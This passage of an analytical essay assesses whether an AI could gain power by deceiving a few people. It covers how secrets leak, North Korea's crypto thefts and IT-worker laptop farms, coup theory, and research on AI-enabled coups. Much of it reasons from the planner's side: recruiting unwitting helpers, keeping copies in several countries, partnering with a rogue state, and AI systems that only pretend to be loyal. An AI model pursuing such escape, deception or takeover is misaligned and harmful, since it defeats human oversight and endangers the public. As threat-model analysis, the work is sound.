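The formula assumes that any one person who talks will expose the plan. It also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, but about 90 percent of the saboteurs in ICCT's dataset worked with at least one other person. Friends may keep each other quiet, which makes silence more likely than the formula implies. But they can also identify each other once the police have caught one of them.

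People who say no and tell nobody are a much smaller problem for the planner. Suppose an AI needs ten helpers. Of every 100 people it approaches, 20 accept, 79 refuse silently and one goes to the police, which ends the plan. The AI then has a 95 percent chance of finding each helper before anyone reports it, by the formula *c*/(*c* + *r*), and a 61 percent chance of finding all ten. It has to approach about 50 people, but after each silent refusal it only has to send another message. If four of the 79 silent refusers reported it instead, its chance of finding all ten would fall from 61 to 11 percent, even though the same number of people would accept.

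Russian recruiters seem to work on this basis. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* quotes a description of their mass recruitment on social media as "trash fishing", because it so rarely works but costs almost nothing. Unlike the employees in the phishing studies, most strangers who get an odd job offer have no security team to forward it to. If they delete it, the recruiter loses nothing.

### How secrets leak

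The physicist David Robert Grimes built a model of how long a group can keep a secret, mainly to show that popular conspiracy theories are implausible. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of *N* people who know the secret has a small probability *p* of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

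φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

He treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. If the group stays the same size, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that came out. The US PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis, each gave about four in a million per person per year. A scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI gave about 245 in a million. With the lowest figure, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent can have about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, but only 125 if it must last a century. With the FBI figure, the five-year limit falls to about 42.

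The main criticism is that all three secrets were exposed. Undiscovered conspiracies can't appear in the data, so the true *p* may be lower. Grimes acknowledges this but says he chose his other numbers to favour the conspirators. For PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although far fewer probably knew about it. That lowers his estimate, but nobody can tell how much the missing cases would change it, because nobody knows how many there are.

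The equations also cap φ at one, because it is a probability, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. This hardly matters for small groups, where φ is close to *Np* and the model gives almost the same answer as *q*ᵏ. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed a different error, which had allowed the chance that a secret was already out to fall as the people who knew it died. He says his conclusions, which assumed groups of constant size, still hold.

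Grimes's model does not fully cover unwitting helpers, because *N* counts only people who know enough about the deception to expose it. A thousand couriers who think they work for a delivery company would add nothing to *N*. If only an AI knew the plan, *N* would be zero, and the model would predict that no human participant could ever leak it.

But people can expose a plan they don't understand. A courier may open a box, complain to the police about unpaid wages or recognize a customer on the news. Outsiders, such as a bank that sees too many transfers, can also notice something. Grimes deliberately excludes outsiders.

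But a leak is useless if nobody acts on it. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years, and they ignored him. A confused complaint from someone who was paid $25 to photograph a gate would be even easier to ignore.

### From one helper to the whole plan

Compartmentalization is most useful if investigators who catch one helper can't find the rest. In the earlier example, each of the hundred helpers had a 1 percent chance of talking. If every helper who talks leads the police to the whole plan, the plan has a 37 percent chance of staying hidden. The chance rises to 61 percent if only half of those who talk lead the police to the whole plan, and to 90 percent if only one in ten does.

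We can't tell from the known cases which of these figures is closest, because police announce the networks they have broken up and seldom those they failed to trace. The cases do show that investigators can find an organiser through a helper who knows very little, since the helper still has a phone and a bank account. Eurojust (2025) reports that in 2025 Romanian, French and British authorities reached the suspected organisers behind hundreds of mules, arresting seven people in Britain and taking measures against 13 suspects in Romania.

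Investigators can sometimes uncover a scheme without starting from one of its helpers. Spanish police began with signs of money laundering at 19 companies and uncovered a network with 67 mules and at least 800 bank accounts, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). The police and their partners arrested four people in three countries. Keeping every mule ignorant of the plan would not have protected an AI running this network from that investigation, because the suspicious pattern was in the accounts.

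When a state runs the operation, investigators often work out what happened without catching the people in charge. Malaysian police arrested both women within three days of Kim Jong-nam's death and identified the four North Koreans, but the men had left the country within hours of the death. Serbia arrested 11 people in September 2025 over provocations in France and Germany, but a twelfth, who had reportedly trained them, remained free.

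The answers can also come late. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 had happened before the summer of 2025, including 20 in 2024. Many became public only when an investigation ended or new evidence tied them to Russia. Meanwhile, serious acts of sabotage and arson linked to Russia rose from 12 in 2023 to 34 in 2024, according to Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*. An investigation that takes a year is too slow to stop a plan that takes a month, although it may prevent the next one.

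The organisers who stayed free usually had a government that would not hand them over. An AI couldn't travel to such a country, but it might not need to if its computers were already in one, or if other copies were running elsewhere.

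## What North Korea has gained by deceiving a few people

North Korea's government employs its hackers and protects them from arrest. Sanctions cut the country off from much legal trade and banking, so it raises a large part of its money by deceiving people abroad. Newsday contrasts it with China, Russia and Iran, which put less of their hacking effort into funding their governments. North Korea is therefore the best real-world test of whether a small, isolated actor can support itself through a few compliant people.

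North Korea is only a partial test, because its rulers already controlled a state before they stole any cryptocurrency, so they started on the fifth rung of the ladder of power. Their thefts can show how much deception adds to the power of people who already have a country, but not whether people without one could gain it by deception.

### Two engineers at Binance

Binance traces the theft of October 29 to June 2026, when one of its engineers clicked an advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a popular programming tool. The security team found the malicious software and replaced the device. But Greig reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) that the hackers had by then learned about the engineer and others on the team. According to Roberts, they had found out who managed the company's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency. Like the first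 employees the Twitter hackers deceived, this engineer gave the intruders information instead of money.

In September a supposed project director contacted a second engineer, whose online profile mentioned his work at Binance. The engineer had one interview with a supposed human resources manager and another with the supposed head of a fake company. The "assignment" he downloaded infected his device, and Binance's security software didn't detect it. By October 20 the hackers were moving from his machine to two others, and on October 29 they reached the tools that control the wallets.

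The first transfers took almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed, and about 50 more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, found that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Binance noticed the first transfers but lost time during the theft working out how to revoke the hackers' access. Months of patience had let the hackers nearly finish the theft before anyone could stop them.

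If the September approach was the only North Korean attempt of 2026 besides the 57 that Binance says it stopped, the hackers took an average of $109 million per attempt, before any of it was frozen. One report could end an attacker's chances in the earlier calculations about phishing, but the hackers Binance caught were out of reach and could try again.

Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that two days after the theft, the FBI blamed the North Korean campaign it calls TraderTraitor. Binance also blames North Korea, as do several companies that trace cryptocurrency. They share information with the FBI, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "absurd" and said her government opposed all malicious acts in cyberspace. She also accused the United States of taking stolen cryptocurrency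 itself, apparently meaning the $15 billion in bitcoin it seized in the Prince Group case.

### The same story three times

*The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes two earlier cases in which North Korea used fake recruiters successfully. The report comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven governments set up after Russia blocked the United Nations panel that had monitored the sanctions. In one case, in 2024, someone posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent a fake test to an employee of Ginco, which stored cryptocurrency for the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. North Korean hackers stole about $308 million, and DMM Bitcoin later closed.

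In February 2025 North Korean hackers deceived a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software the exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. They probably posed as recruiters again. They then changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the people who approved transfers handed over control of a wallet while believing they were approving a routine transfer. Bybit lost nearly $1.5 billion. Requiring several people to approve a payment doesn't help if they all see the same false screen.

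Hackers used a different story on Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the loss to misplaced trust, and Greig reports that the operation involved fake companies. Drift blamed Citrine Sleet, another North Korean group, which had taken $50 million from Radiant Capital in 2024 by posing as a former contractor whom a developer there trusted.

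The fake job test, like the help-desk calls, kept working long after it was well known. It succeeded at Ginco, Safe{Wallet} and Binance over more than two years. The FBI had publicly warned the industry about such approaches in September 2024, and Binance had flagged earlier attempts to reach its staff on LinkedIn. A Binance spokesperson said that employees in roles like the engineer's are not allowed to keep LinkedIn profiles, but did not say whether he had broken that rule.

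North Korean hackers also use one victim to reach the next. In a campaign investigators call FaceStealer, they use people's stolen accounts to invite their contacts to fake video meetings, then play recordings of earlier victims so that the meeting looks full. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the losses at more than $400 million in 18 months.

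*Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the pool of contacts grows exponentially with each victim. But it can't have grown very fast for very long. If the number of victims had started at one and doubled every month, it would have passed 260,000 after 18 months, and the FBI's warrant covered just over 900 videos of victims.

The department's announcement also calls the campaign "Super Intelligence-Enabled". The only use of AI that Greig describes is fake video of well-known cryptocurrency figures, which the hackers used in some cases. Most of the deception depended on real people's accounts and on real recordings and friendships.

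### How much North Korea has stolen

The monitoring team counts only thefts it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty, so its totals are probably too low. Its count for 2025 ends in September, at $1.65 billion. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) quotes the State Department's later figure for the whole year. For 2026, the figure for Binance is official, but the total is only an industry estimate.

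| Year | Official figure | Industry estimate | Largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | About $1.3 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | $2.02 billion by early December | Bybit, $1.46 billion |
| 2026 | More than $6 billion from Binance alone | $7.4 billion by October 30 | Binance, $6.34 billion |

The industry estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from the tracing company Chainalysis, as reported in Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025), which puts the 2025 figure 51 percent above the 2024 one. The 2026 estimate is from TRM Labs, which puts the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion. Both companies sell tracing services, so they benefit if the problem looks large, but their figures are close to the official ones where the two can be compared.

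Nearly all the growth in the totals came from two thefts, not from steady expansion like that of a business that reinvests its profits. Without the largest theft in each year, North Korea took about $0.9 billion in 2024, $0.6 billion in 2025 and $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026. Of the 40 thefts on the monitoring team's list for January 2024 to September 2025, four account for 81 percent of the money. An AI that funded itself this way might go months with little income and then receive a very large sum in one evening.

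### The fake employees and their hosts

North Korea earns steadier income from its IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities and send their pay home. American employers usually mail a laptop to a new remote employee. An accomplice in the United States receives it, keeps it switched on at home and lets the North Korean worker control it from abroad, so the worker appears to be in the country. Investigators call a home full of these laptops a laptop farm.

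In October 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against 14 people. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports the allegation that two Americans and ten people in China held jobs at about 70 companies from 2019 to 2025 and collected about $3 million. The month before the announcement, investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department didn't answer when asked whether the charges and the searches were connected. The $3 million may therefore have nothing to do with the seized devices.

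Prosecutors say one of the Americans lent his name and a fraudulent driver's license, and the other hosted laptops used to earn about $190,000 from five employers. A third man, whom they haven't charged, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. If these allegations are true, the hosts knew they were taking part in a fraud, though some may not have known which country it served.

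Other helpers may know much less. According to the FBI, the workers look for Americans "facing financial stress" and usually pose as Chinese or other East Asian people who need a temporary presence in the United States, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, take drug tests and give fingerprints. Employers use most of these checks to confirm that a real person with the right name exists, which an AI would have trouble proving.

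The workers have also begun hiring freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job for a fraction of the salary. An American then provides the physical presence, a freelancer does the work, and North Korea handles the coordination and deception. This is very close to what people imagine an AI doing, except that an AI could write the code itself and keep the freelancer's pay. When employers discover the scheme, some of the North Korean workers threaten to leak company data, and some have paid helpers to intimidate people in person.

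*Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that the workers brought in $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. This is hard to reconcile with other figures. The monitoring team places 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China, by far the largest group abroad, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* puts a typical worker's earnings at $3,500 to $10,000 a month. Even 1,500 workers earning $10,000 a month would bring in only $180 million a year. Others work from inside North Korea, and the best earn much more, but either there are several times as many workers as the count for China suggests or the revenue estimate is too high.

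The scheme has survived years of arrests. American authorities raided nearly 30 laptop farms in 16 states in 2025, and a year later found more than 40 suspicious homes in Texas alone. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped with the latest case, expects the case to have a limited effect. A host is easy to replace, and losing one costs North Korea a few salaries.

### Position or numbers

North Korea has tried both deceiving many people and deceiving a few with valuable access, so the two approaches can be roughly compared. One group has posed as employers, including AI companies, to infect job seekers' devices. It reached some 30,000 devices and took about $10.7 million. A second group, CryptoCore, contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in 2024 and another 250 people in early 2025. The monitoring team says CryptoCore stole at least $33.5 million, though the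 thefts the team lists for the group total about $82 million.

| Route | People or companies reached | Money taken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-recruiter campaign | Some 30,000 devices | $10.7 million | About $360 a device |
| CryptoCore | About 1,450 people | $33.5–82 million | $23,000–57,000 a person |
| IT workers in the October 2026 case | About 70 companies | $3 million | $43,000 a company |
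| Bybit | One developer at a supplier | $1.46 billion | |
| Binance | One engineer, after a colleague's device had given information away | $6.34 billion | |

At $360 per device, the fake recruiters would have had to infect nearly 18 million devices to match what the hackers took through one engineer at Binance. This is good evidence that, for raising money, the position of the people deceived matters far more than how many there are.

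The comparison makes the targeted approach look better than it is, though, because the last two rows of the table show only successes. Nobody has published how many developers at how many suppliers turned the hackers down. Even so, TraderTraitor took $2.58 billion between January 2024 and September 2025, so it could have failed thousands of times and still earned more per attempt than CryptoCore did per contact.

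Targeting many people can also be a way to reach someone in a useful position. The June advertisement could have caught any programmer who clicked on it, and it happened to catch one at the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. If one infected device in 18 million led to a theft the size of Binance's, that theft alone would double the average value per device. A mass campaign that looks unprofitable may be worth running for the slight chance of catching a very valuable victim, provided somebody checks who the victims are, a task an AI wouldn't find tedious the way people do.

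But very few positions are like the engineer's. Five thefts make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM Labs counts, and Bybit lost less than a quarter of what Binance did. The value of such a position also depends on the employer. At Binance, control of a few developers' machines could give access to billions of dollars, but the company has since tightened its controls on devices and wallets. If other exchanges do the same, attackers may steal much less by getting an engineer to download an assignment.

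### What the money bought

North Korea can print its own money but can't buy much abroad with it, so the best way to judge what these thefts are worth to the country is to compare them with its foreign currency income. The monitoring team estimates that cryptocurrency thefts made up about a third of that income in 2024. If so, the total was about $3.6 billion, and the Binance theft was worth nearly two years of that income when it happened.

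Thefts and arms sales to Russia together made up most of North Korea's foreign income in 2024, and probably let the country earn more than it had before the United Nations tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017. Helping to weaken sanctions may be the most important thing the thefts achieved, because sanctions are one of the main ways other governments put pressure on North Korea. The thefts made the government harder for others to control, though they gave it no new control over anyone else. Arms sales also helped to weaken sanctions, and grew so much that the thefts' share of foreign income fell in 2024 even though the amount stolen rose.

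American officials say the thefts also pay for weapons. One says in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement that North Korea's government "bankrolls its rogue regime and illicit weapons program" this way. The monitoring team reports that nearly all the hackers and IT workers answer to organizations that the United Nations has sanctioned over the weapons programs, such as the Munitions Industry Department. It also reports that North Korean officials have used cryptocurrency in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions.

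None of this evidence traces particular stolen coins to a particular missile, and the eleven governments behind the report all oppose North Korea's weapons programs. 38 North points out that, by the report's own account, the IT workers' earnings also pay for domestic construction and consumer goods. Still, a government that pays for cement with stolen money can spend its other money on missiles, so the total matters more than what the stolen money itself buys.

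The weapons program is also older than the thefts. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017. The stolen money helped keep the program going under sanctions, but the country already had the scientists, the factories and the army. A group that stole the same billions without having these would have been much further from building a missile.

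### What it could not keep

Much of the Binance money never became spendable. Secret Service investigators say they identified and froze stolen funds within minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that by November 23 the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, or about 46 percent of the stolen money. That leaves the hackers at most $3.4 billion, a little less than North Korea's foreign income in 2024. They will keep less than that, because TraderTraitor usually passes stolen funds directly to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

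Freezing stolen money is quicker than returning it. The department started court action over $1.1 billion in November. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the first major recovery as the return of $28 million in early December, which is less than half a percent of what the hackers took.

The freezes were also possible because a large part of the stolen money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that follow the value of the dollar and that their issuers can freeze. At the end of October TRM Labs found that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in currencies that no issuer can freeze. Thieves who exchanged their stablecoins for such currencies sooner would have kept more. North Korea did much better after the Bybit theft, and by September 2025 it had turned all the money into ordinary currency.

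Binance resumed withdrawals after about 48 hours, and by November 3 it had replaced 98 percent of the stolen coins from its reserves and other sources. Roberts reports that the company repeatedly said customers' funds were safe. The theft was the largest in cryptocurrency history, but it interrupted only part of one company's business and gave the hackers no say in how the company was run.

Smaller victims had no such reserves. DMM Bitcoin shut down, and the Indian exchange WazirX, which lost 45 percent of its users' assets in July 2024, had not resumed normal business when the monitoring team reported more than a year later. Theft on this scale can destroy a company, but the companies it destroys are mostly too small to give the thief much money.

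### What an AI would have instead

North Korea had advantages before it deceived anyone, and a lone AI would need a substitute for each of them.

| What North Korea has | How it helps | What an AI might have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Foreign police can't search the buildings where hackers work | Copies running in several countries |
| Trained staff | Military units and a university supply specialists | Copies that share the same skills and need no pay |
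| Protection from arrest | A failed attempt costs almost nothing | No body to arrest, but computers that others can switch off |
| Launderers and bankers abroad | They turn stolen coins into cash | The same launderers, if they will work for it, or suppliers who accept cryptocurrency |
| Ministries, factories and an army | They turn cash into power | Whatever it can buy or rent |

Staff would probably be the easiest part of North Korea's operation for an AI to replace. The monitoring team describes a program that the state has built up over many years, which has had a special unit for cryptocurrency theft since about 2016 and now has more people than ever. A capable AI could copy itself in far less time. Defenders would have AI too, and Binance has already expanded its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour.

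Launderers are harder to do without. In 2024 people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables. They struggled to move the money because they lacked the contacts, and ended up returning it. The country's better hackers rely on helpers in China, Russia, Cambodia and elsewhere, and at least fifteen Chinese banks have handled money from the thefts or the IT workers. North Korea is isolated for a state, but much less isolated than an AI that nobody has agreed to help.

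Protection from arrest matters most because it gives the hackers time, which everything else depends on. TraderTraitor could fail at Binance, learn from it and come back, and the same hackers could still be at work years after the FBI named them. An AI on rented servers might lose its computers after the first failure that investigators traced. It could keep spare copies elsewhere, but each would need a host, and the AI would have to pay for hosting with thefts that draw attention to it. Computing on the scale of the leading AI companies would cost far more than North Korea has ever stolen.

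An AI could get most of these advantages at once by working with a government like North Korea's. The government would supply the buildings, the launderers and the protection, and the AI would supply better hackers. But its officials would control the computers the AI ran on and decide how to spend the money, at least while they could tell what the AI was doing.

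## Whether money and access turn into lasting power

A clerk who believes a false email can send an AI a million dollars in a minute. But to run the clerk's company, the AI would need the payroll staff, auditors and board to keep cooperating, and any of them could refuse at any time.

Each step up the ladder of power needs something that one act of compliance doesn't give.

| Step | What one person's compliance can give | What the step also needs |
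|---|---|---|
| Money to access | A bribed employee's permissions | An employer that doesn't notice in time |
| Access to disruption | A way into the computers | The skill to do damage that staff can't quickly repair |
| Disruption to control of an institution | A signature, a vote or a password | Staff who go on following instructions, and owners and courts that don't step in |
| Control of an institution to control of a state | An order from one general or minister | Soldiers and officials who obey the order and expect others to obey it |
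| Control of a state to decisive power | A ruler's consent | A way to stop everyone else, including foreign governments, from ever undoing it |

Thieves and hackers have often managed the first two steps but rarely tried the others, so the best evidence about those comes from research on how rulers gain and lose power.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, is an influential account of how leaders stay in power. It defines the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as those members whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The winning coalition may be around half the voters in a democracy, or a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

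A ruler who depends on a small coalition of supporters can keep them happy with private rewards such as cash and jobs. In a large coalition, each person's share would be too small, so the ruler does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and courts. An AI that had stolen $3 billion could give $30 million each to 100 generals and officials, but only $300 each to 10 million voters. Stolen money therefore buys the most influence in countries where the ruler depends on few people.

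But those few people already have a patron. In a simple version of the theory, a supporter who helps a challenger has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition, where *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate, because the challenger can choose anyone in the selectorate. If there are 100 places and 10,000 candidates, a general who now gets $1 million a year would be trading it for a 1 percent chance of a place, which would be worth it only if the place paid more than $100 million a year. An AI could avoid this problem by paying in advance, but a general who has already received his $30 million has little reason to stay loyal.

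*Coups* (2025), which extends the theory, finds that coups are likely when the coalition is close to the size that benefits its members least, which can be small or intermediate. Those members may get too little in private rewards and not much from public services. An AI would be more likely to find discontented generals in such a country than in a stable democracy.

### What soldiers expect of each other

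The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had taken part in several of them in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. His book *Seizing Power* rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger side, or a kind of election, won by the more popular side.

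In a coup, an officer will side with whoever she expects the rest of the army to support, whatever she thinks of the president, because joining the losing side could get her shot. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

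Plotters therefore try to make their victory look complete before it is. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They usually seize a radio station and announce that the army has changed sides. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, a researcher, describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Each commander's silence makes the claim more believable to the others.

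This theory supports the sceptics in one respect, because scattered helpers who don't know whom they serve can't change what an army expects. A courier who thinks he works for a delivery company can't reassure a colonel that the other colonels have agreed. But it also supports the other side, because an AI would only have to convince most soldiers that everyone else had accepted its coup, not that the coup was right.

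A very small group can carry out a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. Ghana's new leader, Jerry Rawlings, stayed in power for 19 years, but he had already led a coup and briefly ruled the country in 1979, so soldiers knew who he was. In Gabon, French troops put the president back in office within days. In all three countries, the soldiers could seize power only because thousands of other soldiers did not intervene.

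An AI might be good at producing that inaction, for instance by making each officer believe that the others had already given in. But defenders can use the same tactic against plotters. Orbach recounts how Boris Yeltsin's side defeated the 1991 Soviet coup, although the plotters had far more force. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were leaving the plotters in large numbers, and the plotters became so unsure of their troops that they cancelled an attack on the parliament.

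Controlling the news has also become harder. In 2016, Turkish coup plotters occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach takes this as evidence that plotters in a modern country can't silence the other side and have to compete with it.

He also thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Because the soldiers regarded him as divine, even officers who sympathized with the rebels could no longer support them. An AI that forged messages from colonels could still fail if one trusted person publicly contradicted the messages.

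A coup can also fail because some officers stay loyal to the government, even when the plotters control the messaging. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, cites an attempted coup in Ghana in 1967. The plotters controlled the messaging and senior officers hesitated to oppose them, but loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

Singh found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) goes further, with a mathematical model in which influence comes from arms, command and closeness to power, and extra followers add nothing. If the model is right, an AI would gain more from the commander of the palace guard than from a million admirers. This supports the idea that a few people are enough, but only if they have these sources of influence.

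### Why half of coups succeed

*Coups and regimes* counts 491 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of which succeeded. Capozza argues that this success rate mostly reflects plotters' caution. They wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the record leaves out the coups that nobody dared to attempt. If so, the rate is weak evidence that an AI with a handful of officers would have an even chance.

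A simplified calculation shows how this works. If success is worth *G* to a plotter and failure costs *L*, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above

*L*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are equal, the threshold is one half. An AI with spare copies elsewhere might lose much less by failing. If it stood to lose only a ninth of what it stood to gain, it would try at any chance of success above one in ten. But the officers it needed could still be hanged, so they would want better odds than the AI.

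Keeping power is even harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were dissatisfied and stopped cooperating. A coup can also damage the country the plotters wanted to rule. Aya and Tucker (2026) estimate in *Political Fragility* that coups cut economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and about five points in total over the next five years, with sanctions an important cause in many cases.

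### If machines replace the people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this has always limited them. But they argue that advanced AI could do those people's jobs and obey one person without question. A ruler could then stage a coup without winning over the army, and strikes might achieve little because machines could do the strikers' work.

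They describe three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of state openly insists that military and government AI systems obey him. In the second, the head of an AI company secretly has its systems trained to be loyal to him. Those systems build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which eventually control an army's robots. In the third, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan, outpersuade and hack everyone else.

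Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might be able to seize power with the secret loyalty of 10 percent of the military's AI systems, if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's argument applied to machines. Such a plot may be easier to arrange with AI than with soldiers, because an AI company can test a model's reactions in advance, while a general has to guess what thousands of people will do.

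Davidson and colleagues mostly worry about ambitious humans, but their argument also matters for an AI with its own goals. They note that a human might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that those systems might later take power for themselves. The AI would then need only one compliant person, a ruler who wanted more power and wrongly thought the AI was on his side, even if he wasn't gullible in general.

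The argument assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Two of the three routes also require governments and armies to have already put such systems in important positions. Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that all this was far beyond the AI of the time. Software has since improved very quickly, but better software doesn't by itself supply the robots.

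Armies may also be hard to automate. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious plans for military automation. AI works best where institutions provide stable rules and procedures, so armies that adopt it may end up with more administration. If so, an automated army might still depend on many people to prepare its data, maintain its machines and decide what to do in unfamiliar situations, such as a coup.

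Staying in power without people would be even harder than taking it, because machines break and someone has to replace them. In *Import AI 462*, Clark summarizes a debate on when AI could run its own mines, factories and power supply without human labour. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks it could happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

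Lee argues that making semiconductors depends on knowledge nobody has written down. If everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those workers' tasks because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn by experiment. A new ruler might not need AI to do this work, because he could force people to keep doing it, as dictators do now. But those workers could still sabotage the machines that kept him in power.

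As defences, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An AI secretly loyal to a president would have much more trouble helping to stage one if a rival company's AI controlled half the tanks. The researchers also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but think no one person could remove them all.

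If Davidson and colleagues are right, sceptics can no longer argue that seizing power requires millions of cooperative humans. But the people Davidson's group worries about, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies, already control institutions. An AI that began with stolen money would still have to reach one of them or buy its own automated workforce.

### What stolen billions buy

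Even the $6.3 billion Binance theft was small by the standards of a leading AI company. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The theft equaled about 34 days of that revenue. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Paying for them would take about 140 thefts as large as the one from Binance, even if nobody froze any of the money.

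The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic doesn't have $895 billion either. Bringing in that much revenue would take 13 years at its third-quarter rate, and it made an operating loss. It can make commitments that large because suppliers expect customers to keep paying it and investors to keep funding it. A thief whom nobody trusts would have to pay in advance. So even in business, getting very large resources depends on many people continuing to cooperate.

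An AI might not need to match a company's computing budget, because much of that budget goes into developing new models and serving customers. A leading model that escaped would already be trained, so it would have to pay only to run itself.

If an AI kept $3.4 billion, the most the Binance thieves could still have after the freezes, and rented H100-type AI chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it could run about 194,000 of them for a year. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 100 million such chips by 2030, more than 500 times as many.

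The stolen money could still pay for a lot of work. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second, as Karnofsky assumes, those chips could run about 1.6 million copies. That figure is very uncertain, as Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of the human brain's computation that range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the same chips could do the work of between 1,600 and 16 million people.

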